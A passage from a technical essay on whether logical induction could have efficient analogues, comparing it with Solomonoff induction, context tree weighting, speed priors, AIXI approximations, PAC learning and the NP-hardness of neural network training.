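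- αₙ if M rejects, and "0 = 1" if M accepts. Every sentence in this sequence is refutable.

Running M takes polynomial time, so both sequences are efficiently computable. If the market is a logical inductor, the price of αₙ on day n therefore converges to $1 along the values of n for which M accepts and to $0 along the others. From some day on, the price is above 50 cents exactly when M accepts. Testing whether it is above 50 cents takes n^c steps to compute the price, plus a little more to write down αₙ and make the comparison. The total is less than n^(c+1) for large n, so this test is one of the programs whose output differs from M's infinitely often. That contradicts the test's agreement with M from some day on, so the market can't be a logical inductor.

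For c = 3, the market can take a billion steps on day 1,000, while M may take up to 10^15. The criterion would require the market to get the outcomes of such computations right using a millionth of the steps, on every day from some point on. A larger c doesn't help, because there is a slower M that traders still have time to run.

A more direct argument uses a trader that runs the market's own program. Let χₙ be the sentence "my price on day n is below 50 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's price for χₙ on day n converges to 50 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it will fall on. But if the market takes only n^c steps, a trader can compute the price before placing its order. If the price is below 50 cents, χₙ is true and the trader buys a share. Otherwise χₙ is false and the trader sells one. The order is a fixed number of shares,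 so it meets the continuity requirement. The trader gains at least 50 cents on each trade, and if it waits for a proof or refutation of one χₙ before trading in another, it never risks more than 50 cents at a time. A logical inductor must therefore be too slow for any of its traders to simulate.

Any deductive process can release its theorems later, so that each day's work is small, and the same contradiction follows, so slow proofs are not the cause. The argument leaves open running times that grow only slightly faster than every polynomial, such as n^(log n), but with base-2 logarithms that is already about 10^30 steps on day 1,000.

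### What an efficient program can still achieve

An efficient program can match all of LIA's prices in the limit. On day n, it spends n steps recomputing LIA's price lists from the beginning, then publishes the last list it finishes. It eventually finishes every list, so each price converges to the same value as in LIA. The prices are therefore coherent in the limit, and no unprovable sentence becomes certain. But if one list takes 10^46 tests, as in the example with 20 sentences, the program won't publish it before day 10^46. This market isn't a logical inductor, because provability induction fails for some sequences.

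It follows that an efficient algorithm can satisfy a guarantee that concerns only the limit. Such a guarantee is worth very little, because a program can satisfy it while falling further and further behind. The logical induction criterion also requires timely learning, which no polynomial-time market can achieve in full.

An efficient analogue therefore needs a weaker criterion. The obvious change is to limit the traders' running time, say to n² steps on day n. A market that takes n³ steps is then too slow for the traders to simulate, and neither argument applies to it. Provability induction would cover only patterns that these traders can write down and bet on, so it would not cover the answers of a program like M that needs n⁵ steps.

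Avoiding the contradiction still leaves the problem of finding prices that the remaining traders can't exploit, and LIA's method is slow even for simple traders if their orders interact. Researchers have since proposed algorithms for several weakened criteria. Kosoy's claim could still be true, because she expected efficient analogues only for some large natural class of problems. But nobody can confirm it by finding a faster way to satisfy the original definition.

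### Should an uncomputable wait discourage anyone?

Mennen used the limit on waiting times to argue that logical induction is a poor precedent for practical algorithms. He thought that finding an algorithm that takes n^12 steps would still be an encouraging sign, even though that is 10^36 steps for n = 1,000. The history of primality testing supports this view. The first proven polynomial-time test, from 2002, had a running time of roughly the 12th power of the number of digits, and within a few years mathematicians had a version that took roughly the sixth. But if a problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, finding an exponential-time one does not suggest that the problem is easy in practice. Mennen considered logical induction roughly analogous to this second case, except that the obstacle is computability instead of efficiency.

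Mennen then offered what he thought might be a better analogy, using two classes of problems called PP and BPP. Both concern fast programs that use random numbers. For a problem in PP, the program only has to be right more than half the time, and the margin can be tiny. For a problem in BPP, it has to be right at least, say, two-thirds of the time. Running either kind of program many times and taking a majority vote makes it more reliable, but the number of runs needed grows as the margin shrinks. A margin of 2^(−50) requires about 2^100, or 10^30, runs. Mennen imagined a PP algorithm for a problem outside BPP, though he noted that complexity theorists can't yet prove such problems exist. Each run would be fast, but no one could ever do enough of them. Similarly, he expected that an efficient approximation to logical induction could finish each day's work in a reasonable time, but couldn't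 get through enough days for its probabilities to become accurate.

Mennen's simpler comparison applies more literally than he claimed, because the derivation about polynomial time shows that provably no polynomial-time algorithm satisfies the criterion, and LIA is a very slow algorithm that does. Still, a bad worst case doesn't rule out good methods for the cases people care about. Satisfiability solvers, for example, are fast because industrial problems have structure they can exploit. People always knew they could try every assignment, but that gave them no reason to expect fast solvers. The example therefore supports Kosoy's view that an efficient analogue could exist, but also Mennen's view that LIA isn't evidence for one.

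The best reply to Mennen is that a logical inductor can be useful long before its prices are close to their limits. Garrabrant and colleagues emphasise timely learning over coherence in the limit, which they point out was already achieved by an algorithm Abram Demski published in 2012. One of their examples is a slow program, prg, that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The prices on day n of "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" eventually add up to about $1, however long it takes to run prg on n. For any fixed n, one of these prices goes to $1 in the limit and the other two go to $0. A market that prices each of them at 33 cents is far from that limit, but its prices already reflect the useful fact that prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2.

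The market can also take the sentences faster than one per day. If a program can efficiently write down a sequence of theorems, it can also write down every second one, or the n²th theorem on day n. Provability induction applies to all of these sequences, so the market can move through the theorems at any polynomial rate and its prices for them will still approach 1.

Mennen had anticipated this reply. He agreed that the paper gives "interesting subtler senses" in which one can take the prices seriously before they approach their limits. But these results all show that some pattern will eventually hold, in the same sense of "eventually" as before. He concluded that they aren't strong evidence the patterns will emerge in a reasonable time.

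Provability induction guarantees that a logical inductor will eventually assign high probability to the theorems in any efficiently computable sequence, but no program can calculate the waiting time for every such sequence. For any provable φ, the sequence φ, φ, φ, ... is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so such a program could calculate the waiting time for every provable sentence, which is impossible.

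The problem arises even when each sentence can be settled by a calculation of known length, so extremely long proofs are not its only source. Take a program M and write down "0 = 0" every day, except that if M halts after exactly T steps, write down χ_T on day T, where χ_T is again the sentence "my price on day T is below 50 cents". Make a second sequence the same way, but with "not χ_T" on that day. One of the two consists entirely of theorems. If T is large, χ_T and its negation both have prices near 50 cents on day T, so neither sequence's prices can stay above 60 cents from any earlier day on. A program that calculated waiting times for a 60-cent threshold would therefore put an upper limit on T. One could run M for that long, check the small values of T as well, and know whether M ever halts. The waiting time is uncomputable here because a simple pattern can hold for any length of time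 before an exception turns up.

These proofs rule out a method that works for all sequences at once. For one particular sequence, such as the late digits of pi, the waiting time is a fixed number. An algorithm could also have a small, computable waiting time for a restricted family of sequences. Garrabrant and colleagues expected a tradeoff between the time a logical inductor spends on each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge, but they left it to others to work out how large the tradeoff is.

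## Solomonoff induction and its computable descendants

One of Kosoy's two precedents for an efficient analogue is Solomonoff induction, which predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. It has an explicit limit on its total error, which the logical induction criterion lacks. No program can carry it out, but people have built working predictors that resemble it. How much this precedent helps Kosoy's case depends on what those predictors can do and whether the theory helped anyone find them.

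### The universal mixture and its error bound

Suppose an unknown process, possibly a random one, produces a sequence of bits. Before each bit, a predictor has to state the probability that it will be a 1. Solomonoff's predictor averages over every process that a program can simulate. It gives a process ν an initial weight of about 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν. The universal mixture ξ is the weighted sum

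ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x),

where ν(x) is the probability that ν produces a sequence beginning with the string x. (A constant factor of at least 1 makes the weights add up to 1.) The predicted probability of a 1 after x is ξ(x1)/ξ(x). As bits arrive, weight shifts towards the processes that predicted them well.

Another definition, which gives almost the same thing, takes M(x) to be the probability that a universal computer's output begins with x when its program is a string of coin flips. A particular 10-bit program then turns up with probability 2^(−10), so short programs count for more. Mathematicians call M a universal semimeasure, rather than a measure, because some programs stop printing after x, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x).

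Let μ be the true process and K its complexity. No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K) × μ(x) for every string x. The same bound holds for every process in the mixture, with a constant factor that depends on the process. This property is called dominance.

Solomonoff's error bound follows quickly. By dominance, the logarithm (to base 2) of μ(x)/ξ(x) is at most K, however long x is. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each bit. If the true probability of a 1 is p and the mixture predicts q, the expected value of the term is the relative entropy between p and q, which is always at least (2/ln 2) × (p − q)². Adding up all the bits gives

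expected total of (p − q)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35 K.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) uses a version that counts the errors on both possible bits and is therefore twice as large.

For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the total squared error is at most 34.7. Each prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of such predictions is at most about 3,470, even if the sequence never ends. Someone who uses the mixture to predict a million bits can expect at least 996,530 predictions to be within 0.1 of the truth.

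The argument is even simpler if the source is deterministic. Then μ(x) is 1 for the strings that occur, so ξ(x) never falls below 2^(−100). Whenever the mixture gives the actual next bit a probability of 50% or less, ξ(x) at least halves, so this can happen at most 100 times.

The bound limits how many errors the mixture makes, but not when it makes them. For example, a program might print zeros until another program halts and ones from then on. If both programs are short, the sequence has low complexity and the mixture makes few errors on it, but the switch to ones may come after 10^100 bits. No program can calculate when the last error will occur, and the same is true of the waiting times of logical inductors. The bound is still useful because it also limits the number of errors in any stretch of the sequence.

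The mixture can't be computable. If a program could work out which next bit has the higher probability under the mixture, another program could run it and always print the opposite bit. The mixture would then give the wrong bit the higher probability at every step of a computable sequence, which contradicts the bound.

However, the proof of the bound also works for a mixture over any list of processes, with log₂(1/w) in place of K, where w is the weight of the true process. Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter present the theory this way in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). With 1,000 processes of equal weight, log₂(1/w) is about 10, and the total squared error is at most 3.5 if one of them is the true process. So a smaller mixture keeps the guarantee for every process it contains. The remaining problem is to find a class of processes that is large enough to be interesting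 and that a computer can average over quickly.

### Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting does this for sources in which the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits. It represents each such source as a suffix tree. To find the probability that the next bit is a 1, one starts at the root and reads backwards from the most recent bit, taking one branch for a 0 and the other for a 1, until one reaches the leaf that holds that probability. Branches can differ in length, so the probability may depend on only the last bit in some contexts and on the last five in others.

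The algorithm has to learn both the shape of the tree and the probabilities at its leaves. It estimates the probabilities with a formula by Raphail Krichevsky and Victor Trofimov. After *a* zeros and *b* ones at a leaf, it predicts a 1 with probability (*b* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1). After one zero and three ones, this is 3.5/5, or 70%. The algorithm assigns prior weights to tree shapes as if a coin flip at each node decided whether to split it, down to a maximum depth. Larger trees therefore start with less weight, as longer programs do in Solomonoff induction.

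The number of shapes grows extremely fast. A tree of depth at most d + 1 is either a single leaf or a split with two trees of depth at most d below it, so N(d + 1) = N(d)² + 1. This gives 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330 shapes for depths 0 to 5, and more than 10^181 for depth 10. Context tree weighting averages over all of them exactly, with no sampling. Joel Veness and colleagues give the formula in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010). Each node stores a number P, which at the maximum depth is just the probability that the Krichevsky–Trofimov formula gives to the bits seen at that node. At every other node,

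P = 1/2 × (the formula's probability for the bits seen at this node) + 1/2 × (P of one child) × (P of the other child).

The number at the root equals the full weighted sum over all the trees.

To see why, take a maximum depth of 2. The root is either a leaf or a split, and if it splits, each of its two children is also either a leaf or a split. That makes five trees, four of which split at the root. A tree's prior weight and the probability it gives to the data are both products with one factor for each leaf. The sum over the four trees therefore has the form ac + ad + bc + bd, or (a + b)(c + d), where a and b are the leaf and split terms for one child, and c and d are those for the other. The formula uses this factored form at every node, so the saving multiplies with each level. A new bit changes the stored numbers only along the path of the most recent bits. At depth 5 that path has six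 nodes, so six updates replace 458,330, one for each tree. In general, the work per bit grows in proportion to the depth D, whereas going through the trees one by one takes on the order of 2^(2^D) steps, as Veness and colleagues note in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009).

With a maximum depth of 1 there are only two trees, so the calculation can be done by hand. Suppose the sequence begins with a 0, which serves as the first context, and the next eight bits are 10101010. The single leaf counts four zeros and four ones and gives these bits a probability of about 0.001. The split tree counts four ones after zeros and four zeros after ones and gives them a probability of about 0.075, so it now holds 98.6% of the weight. Since the last bit was a 0, the split tree gives a 90% probability that the next bit is a 1, the single leaf gives 50%, and the mixture gives 89%.

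Context tree weighting also has an error bound for finite sequences. Suppose the maximum depth is 5 and the true source is a tree with four leaves at depth 2. The bound limits how much the predictor's log loss exceeds that of the true source. This tree has seven nodes and a prior weight of 2^(−7), which adds 7 bits to the bound. Learning the probability at a leaf with m observed bits adds at most ½ log₂ m + 1 bits. Over a sequence of 10,000 bits, the total is at most about 34 bits, so the expected total squared error is at most about 12. Context tree weighting is therefore an efficient analogue in the full sense, with an error limit that can be calculated in advance.

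Context tree weighting covers a much narrower class of sources than Solomonoff's mixture. A short program can print the binary digits of pi, so Solomonoff's mixture would make only a limited number of errors on them. With suffix trees of depth 5, context tree weighting would presumably keep predicting about 50% forever, because each digit looks like a coin flip given only the previous five. Factoring the sum requires the two halves of a tree to be independent. Programs in general have no such structure, so nothing similar works for a mixture over programs.

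Frans Willems, Yuri Shtarkov and Tjalling Tjalkens published the method in 1995 for data compression, and it did not come from Solomonoff's theory. Compression is closely related to prediction because a predictor that gives the actual next bit probability q lets one encode that bit in about log₂(1/q) bits. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge this origin in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, but they reinterpret the method as a way to approximate M, an ideal they already had in mind.

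### Levin search and the speed priors

In 1973, Leonid Levin proposed a search through all programs for problems whose solutions a computer can check. It runs the programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a version that works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of length ℓ ≤ i for 2^(i−ℓ) steps. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps finishes in phase 30, and the first 30 phases take about 6 × 10^10 steps, or around a minute at a billion steps per second. For a 100-bit program that also needs 1,000 steps, the search takes about 3 × 10^35 steps, or nearly 10^19 years.

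Levin search is almost optimal asymptotically. It is slower than any given program that solves the problem by a factor that depends on the program's length and hardly at all on the problem's size. If P = NP, Levin search already finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time, even if nobody has discovered a fast algorithm. But if the fast algorithm took 100 bits to write down, the search would take longer than a human lifetime. A method can therefore have the best possible growth rate and an explicit bound on its running time and still be useless.

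Levin search developed alongside Solomonoff's theory more than from it. Levin belonged to the Moscow school of Andrey Kolmogorov, who had independently arrived at Solomonoff's idea of measuring complexity by program length, and in 1970 Levin and Alexander Zvonkin published work on the universal semimeasure. Filan and colleagues name the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2004, as a practical system inspired by Levin search. It stores programs that solved earlier problems and can reuse them, so the new code it has to find for the next problem can be short. Filan and colleagues also mention a method that groups data by how well pairs of files compress together, using an ordinary compressor in place of Kolmogorov's uncomputable measure.

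Speed priors do descend directly from Solomonoff's theory. In 2002, Schmidhuber proposed changing the weights so that slow programs count for less, which makes the mixture computable. Filan and colleagues studied his prior and a variant of their own:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x),

where the sum runs over the programs p that print x, ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. Schmidhuber's prior is the same sum with 2^(−2ℓ(p)) in place of 2^(−ℓ(p)), up to a constant factor.

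Suppose a 100-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. The variant then gives these bits a probability of at least 2^(−100)/n². By the halving argument, it makes at most 100 + 2 log₂ n errors, or about 140 in the first million bits. Schmidhuber's prior doubles the term for the program's length, which raises the limit to about 240 errors. Filan and colleagues also prove that if a random source's probabilities are computable in polynomial time, the variant's extra loss over n bits, compared with a predictor that knows the source, grows no faster than √(n log n). They could not prove this for Schmidhuber's prior and suspect it is false for it.

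The guarantees are almost as good as Solomonoff's, but the running times are long. Filan and colleagues show how to approximate Schmidhuber's prior in exponential time and their own in doubly exponential time. Neither prior can be approximated in polynomial time to any useful fixed accuracy. If one could, a polynomial-time program could run the approximation and always print the bit to which it assigned lower probability. The approximation would then be wrong about every bit, but both priors make few errors on any sequence that a polynomial-time program can generate. A predictor that succeeds on all such sequences therefore cannot run in polynomial time itself. The trader that simulates a polynomial-time market exploits it for the same reason.

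Schmidhuber's prior needs only polynomial time on a sequence that some program p prints in polynomial time. But the step count in the proof contains the factor 2^(2ℓ(p)), which is about 10^60 for a 100-bit program. A theorem can call an algorithm efficient despite a constant this large, so a polynomial-time analogue of logical induction might still be impractical.

Vladimir Vovk's 1989 polynomial-time predictor avoids this impossibility by handling only sources whose running time and program length stay within limits chosen beforehand. Filan and colleagues consider the choice of limits arbitrary, since the predictor can fail on any source that is slightly too slow, and they prefer a prior that covers all polynomials at once. But covering all polynomials at once rules out a polynomial-time predictor. Limiting the traders in a logical induction market to n² steps involves the same tradeoff.

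### Agents and networks modelled on the ideal

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. It predicts the consequences of its actions with a universal mixture and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness and colleagues replaced both uncomputable parts with computable methods. A version of context tree weighting that also reads the agent's actions makes the predictions. Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by random trial and had already worked well in computer Go, chooses the actions. The agent learned small games such as tic-tac-toe and a simplified poker by playing them.

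Veness and colleagues used the theory to work out which two components an agent needs and what each should approximate. But both components already existed, and neither came from the theory. The agent is also limited to patterns that a suffix tree can express. Its planning guarantee is asymptotic, since the estimated values of its actions are only certain to converge as the number of simulated futures goes to infinity.

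*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), by Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, describes a more direct descendant, in which neural networks are trained to predict the output of random programs run on universal Turing machines. If one draws sources at random according to their weights and trains a network to minimise its average log loss (the logarithm of 1/q, where q is the probability it gave to what happened), the mixture ξ has the lowest possible loss. Any other predictor's loss is higher by the relative entropy between ξ and that predictor. A perfectly trained network would therefore reproduce the mixture. Limiting the programs' length and running time makes the mixture computable, and one can relax the limits as the networks grow. Grau-Moya and colleagues concluded that data from random programs is a valuable resource for this kind of training.

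A real network comes close to the minimum loss without reaching it, and its error on a single source can be much larger than this small gap suggests. Li and Teng consider a predictor whose average log loss exceeds that of the mixture by η bits over the whole sequence. They prove that its extra squared error is at most η ln 2 when averaged over the sources according to their weights, but can be of the order of η × 2^K for a single source of complexity K.

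The construction behind this second result is simple. Suppose the mixture gives a certain opening string a probability of 2^(−30), and a particular source always begins with that string. A network could predict 50% for each of the next million bits after this opening, even if the source determines every one of them. It would rarely meet the opening in training, so the million useless predictions would raise its average loss by less than 0.001 bits. (Li and Teng say that they used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs and then checked them, but one can verify this example by hand.)

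Solomonoff's bound holds for every source separately, but training an approximate version preserves it only on average. Li and Teng also show how to limit the error on a chosen family of sources. If the family makes up a fraction λ of the training data, the extra error on it is of the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was under the original weights. At 1% of the data, that is about 7 bits plus 100 times η. A result like this would fit Kosoy's "large natural class" fairly well if someone can specify the class in advance.

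*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) also starts from the ideal. It describes a network for visual puzzles that is meant to approximate the best possible compressor, with no prior training on other puzzles. The Hutter Prize, a competition to compress a large extract from Wikipedia, inspired the work.

It's harder to say whether large language models belong on the list. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they do. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) replies that predicting or compressing text well doesn't show that a model weights programs by 2^(−length), because a model can favour statistically simple strings without doing so. The reply is right about what the evidence shows. Even if language models approximate the universal mixture, people developed them from earlier statistical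 and neural language models without needing Solomonoff's theory. They would then show that an uncomputable ideal can have a practical approximation, but not that studying the ideal is a good way to find one.

### Did the theory give rise to ensemble methods?

The history of the best-known ensemble methods doesn't support MIRI's claim that Solomonoff induction "gave rise to" them. Leo Breiman's bagging, from 1996, trains copies of a model on random resamples of the data and averages their predictions. The resampling comes from the bootstrap, a statistical technique that Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. Boosting began in the late 1980s, when Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether one can combine many rules that are slightly better than chance into one accurate rule. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that one can. Economists had been averaging forecasts since at least 1969, when John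 Bates and Clive Granger published a paper on it.

The case for Solomonoff's influence is stronger for Bayesian averaging, which weights models by a prior and by how well they predicted the data. Thomas Dietterich calls it the original ensemble method in one of the two reviews of ensemble methods that Garrabrant and colleagues cite, and Solomonoff induction is an instance of it. But Bayesian averaging belongs to Bayesian statistics in general, so Solomonoff's theory and the practical methods share an origin here. Solomonoff's theory plausibly had some influence on the aggregation of expert predictions, since Vovk, one of the founders of that field, had worked on Kolmogorov complexity.

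Bagging and boosting also work differently from a Bayesian mixture. If a coin is fair, and one model always gives heads a 70% chance while another always gives it 30%, a plain average of the two is exactly right. A Bayesian mixture of the two is nearly always wrong after many tosses, because chance differences in the number of heads accumulate until one model holds almost all the weight. The mixture weights each model by the probability that it is true, and here neither is. Many practical ensembles succeed because their members' errors cancel out, which Solomonoff's theory doesn't explain.

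Solomonoff induction has influenced practical compression indirectly through the Hutter Prize. Hutter founded the prize in 2006 on the premise, drawn from the theory, that compressing well requires intelligence. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), the top entry is a variant of CMIX, a program that predicts each bit with an ensemble of neural networks. CMIX took much of its technique for mixing predictions from PAQ, an earlier family of compression programs, so the winning methods came mostly from practical work on data compression.

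Garrabrant and colleagues call LIA a "Solomonoff-style" approach and claim only that it strongly resembles popular algorithms in statistics and machine learning. It does, but this is weaker evidence that LIA will lead to a practical method than if those algorithms had been derived from such an approach.

### How logical induction compares

Before he found logical induction, Garrabrant asked what the correct resource-bounded analogue of Solomonoff induction is. He imagined a program E that takes a number n and answers yes or no, and a predictor that must assign a probability to each answer in less time than E takes. He distinguished three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the predictor always has time to compute the earlier answers before the next question, and Garrabrant considered this case almost completely solved. At the middle level, E always answers eventually, but perhaps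 long after many later questions have come up. He had found that one of the most valuable properties from the easiest level is provably impossible there. At the hardest level, E may never answer. This level includes the case he cared about most, where E outputs yes for provable sentences and no for refutable ones, and never halts on the rest.

Logical induction deals with the hardest level and includes ordinary sequence prediction as a special case. We can add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, each standing for a statement about which the axioms imply nothing. The string 011 then corresponds to the sentence "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃". Let P(x) be the limit of a logical inductor's prices for the sentence that corresponds to x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P dominates the universal semimeasure M, meaning that some constant C > 0 satisfies P(x) > C × M(x) for every string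 x. Predicting with P therefore has an error bound like Solomonoff's, with log₂(1/C) added to K.

M, however, does not dominate P. The limiting prices give a positive probability to all the axioms of Peano arithmetic being true together, even though there are infinitely many of them. M can't do this, because a computer that ran on coin flips would then have a positive chance of printing a complete and consistent list of which sentences of arithmetic are true and which are false, and that is known to be impossible. For the same reason, one can't apply Solomonoff's theory to logical uncertainty just by encoding sentences as bits and conditioning M on more axioms each day. The probability that M gives to the axioms so far shrinks to zero, so the conditional probabilities may become unreliable.

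Strict dominance is a property of P, which no logical inductor outputs on any day. Logical induction therefore inherits Solomonoff's bound only for P, which is uncomputable, as M and anything that dominates it must be. Strict dominance thus does not provide a computable improvement on Solomonoff induction. The theorem also leaves open how small C is.

LIA has one explicit bound at finite times. The inequality in its proof limits what a copy of a trader with weight w can win to 3/w dollars. If the weight is 2^(−100), this is about 4 × 10^30 dollars, so a trader that gains a dollar a day from LIA's mistakes could in principle continue for that many days. Solomonoff's mixture makes at most 100 errors on a source with the same weight. Its limit is so much lower because a source multiplies its share of the weight whenever it predicts better than the others, and soon dominates the mixture, whereas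 TradingFirm never raises a successful trader's weight. Other logical inductors needn't satisfy even LIA's bound, because the criterion allows any finite number of bad days.

Kosoy objected to a summary that contrasted logical induction with Solomonoff induction in terms of computability. She pointed out that Solomonoff induction becomes computable if one limits the complexity of the programs, and logical induction becomes uncomputable if one removes the limit on the traders. For example, a mixture over programs of at most 100 bits with a fixed time limit is computable. It would have to run about 10^30 programs, but it would keep the bound of 34.7 for every source it contains. Conversely, a market that withstood every computable trader, however slow, couldn't be computable, because one of those traders would simulate it.

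Kosoy's point removes an apparent advantage of LIA but doesn't explain why only one of the two theories has an error bound. Much of the explanation is the timing of feedback. In sequence prediction, the true bit arrives before the next prediction is due, so every error immediately reduces the weight of the wrong hypotheses. When feedback is delayed, a predictor can repeat the same mistake on every question that comes up before the correction arrives. If the answers arrive 1,000 steps late, a limit of 100 errors can grow to about 100,000. For theorems, no computable function limits how long the proof may take, so multiplying the error limit by a delay can't give a bound that covers them all.

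## Empirical risk minimisation and neural networks

Kosoy's other precedent comes from statistical learning theory. A learner receives labelled examples, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam", and has to label new ones. Each example comes with its label, so there is no delay in feedback. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from a fixed class of rules, one that makes the fewest errors on the examples.

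Kosoy argued that ERM provably converges to the best rule in the class whenever the class has a finite VC dimension. Neural networks of a fixed size have a finite VC dimension, and large ones can approximate anything a computer can calculate in a limited time. Finding the best network is NP-hard, but gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error, works well in practice. She expected mathematicians eventually to describe a large natural class of problems on which gradient descent provably comes close to the best network.

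This precedent has an advantage over Solomonoff induction because nobody disputes that neural networks are useful. It is less clear how much ERM theory has to do with their success.

### How many examples ERM needs

Leslie Valiant introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning in 1984. A class of rules is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm and a function m(ε, δ) such that, given m(ε, δ) independent examples, the algorithm has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same distribution. The same algorithm and function must work for every true rule in the class and every distribution of cases. Valiant also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time, but many later textbooks treat running time separately.

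Suppose the class is finite and one of its rules is always right. ERM then returns a rule that fits all the examples, and the risk is that a bad rule fits them by luck. A rule that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases gets m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). If the class has |H| rules, the chance that any bad one fits is at most |H| × e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

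m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε.

For example, let the class consist of all programs of at most 100 bits, with a time limit so that each gives an answer. There are about 2.5 × 10^30 such programs. For an error of 5% and a confidence of 99%, the formula gives about 1,500 examples. This data set is small, but a computer that tested a billion billion programs per second would take 80,000 years to try them all. Each additional bit of program length adds only 14 examples but doubles the number of programs to search.

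If no rule in the class is perfect, ERM can still get within 5 percentage points of the best one. The bound then rises to about 60,000 examples, because the learner has to compare error rates instead of discarding every rule that makes a mistake.

### VC dimension and structural risk minimisation

For an infinite class of rules, such as all the straight lines that could divide a plane into a "spam" side and a "not spam" side, we count the different ways the class can label a given set of points instead of counting the rules. Lines can label three points (not in a row) in all eight possible ways, but they can't label any four points in all sixteen. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way, so it is 3 for lines in the plane.

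Once the number of points exceeds the VC dimension, the number of ways to label them grows much more slowly. A class with VC dimension d can label m points in at most (em/d)^d ways, for m at least d. Lines can therefore label 100 points in fewer than 750,000 of the roughly 10^30 possible ways. On any given data set, the infinite class behaves like a finite one of moderate size, so a version of the earlier argument applies. For lines, 1,700 examples are enough for an error of 5% with 99% confidence.

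Shalev-Shwartz, in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, calls the general result the fundamental theorem of learning theory. A class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and in that case ERM learns it. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is infinite, no algorithm can learn the class in this sense, because for any number of examples there is a larger set of points on which the labels already seen give no information about the others.

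People often don't know in advance how complicated a rule they need. Structural risk minimisation handles this with a sequence of classes, each containing the one before, such as polynomials of degree at most 1, 2, 3 and so on. It chooses the rule that minimises the error on the examples plus a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the smallest class containing the rule. The union of the classes may have infinite VC dimension, in which case the number of examples needed depends on which class contains a good rule, so convergence is pointwise instead of uniform.

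Programs again make a simple example. Give each ℓ-bit program the weight 2^(−ℓ), as in Solomonoff induction, and write the programs so that none is the beginning of another. With 99% confidence, every ℓ-bit program that fits all m examples has an error of at most

(ℓ ln 2 + ln 100) / m.

With 1,500 examples, this is 1.2% for a program of 20 bits, 4.9% for one of 100 bits and 47% for one of 1,000 bits. The learner can calculate the figure for any program it finds. Kosoy compared logical induction to structural risk minimisation because both converge more slowly to complicated patterns. But structural risk minimisation gives an explicit bound for each rule, whereas the logical induction criterion gives none. Kosoy and nostalgebraist also disagreed about whether the order of the classes is special.

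The bounds depend heavily on the assumption that examples are independent draws from a fixed source, which gives each example a known chance of exposing a bad rule. Proofs don't arrive as independent draws from a fixed source, so early evidence for a mathematical pattern doesn't limit the chance of a later exception the way a random sample would.

### Why exact training is hard

None of this makes ERM fast. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with n binary inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node. Each node checks whether the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make this network fit a given set of examples.

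The proof translates the set splitting problem into training examples. The problem is to divide people into two teams so that no group on a given list is entirely in one team. The network has one input per person. The positive examples are the one with all zeros and, for each group, the one with ones for exactly its members. For each person, the example with a single 1 for that person is negative.

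Suppose the output node returns yes only if both hidden nodes do. One of the hidden nodes must then return no on each person's negative example, and that node determines the person's team. If all the members of a group were in the same team, each of their weights at that team's node would be low enough on its own to make the node return no. The sum of the weights would be lower still, so the node would also return no on the group's positive example. Weights that fit the examples therefore exist exactly when there is a valid division into teams. Blum and Rivest add six more examples, on three additional inputs, to prevent the output node from combining the hidden nodes' outputs in some other way.

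Bhaskar DasGupta, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1994 that fitting the data can also be NP-complete for networks with continuous nodes. They stressed that the VC dimension isn't the obstacle, because it grows slowly. According to *Training Neural Networks is ∃R-complete* (2021), training is NP-hard even for a single ReLU neuron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The ∃R in the title is a class of problems that is probably harder than NP and includes deciding whether polynomial equations have a solution in real numbers.

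If fitting examples is hard, then a kind of learning is hard too. When the data distribution puts equal probability on each example in a set that is hard to fit, any learner with a small enough error must fit them all. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) notes that this argument assumes that the data may have any distribution and that the learner must output a rule from the original class.

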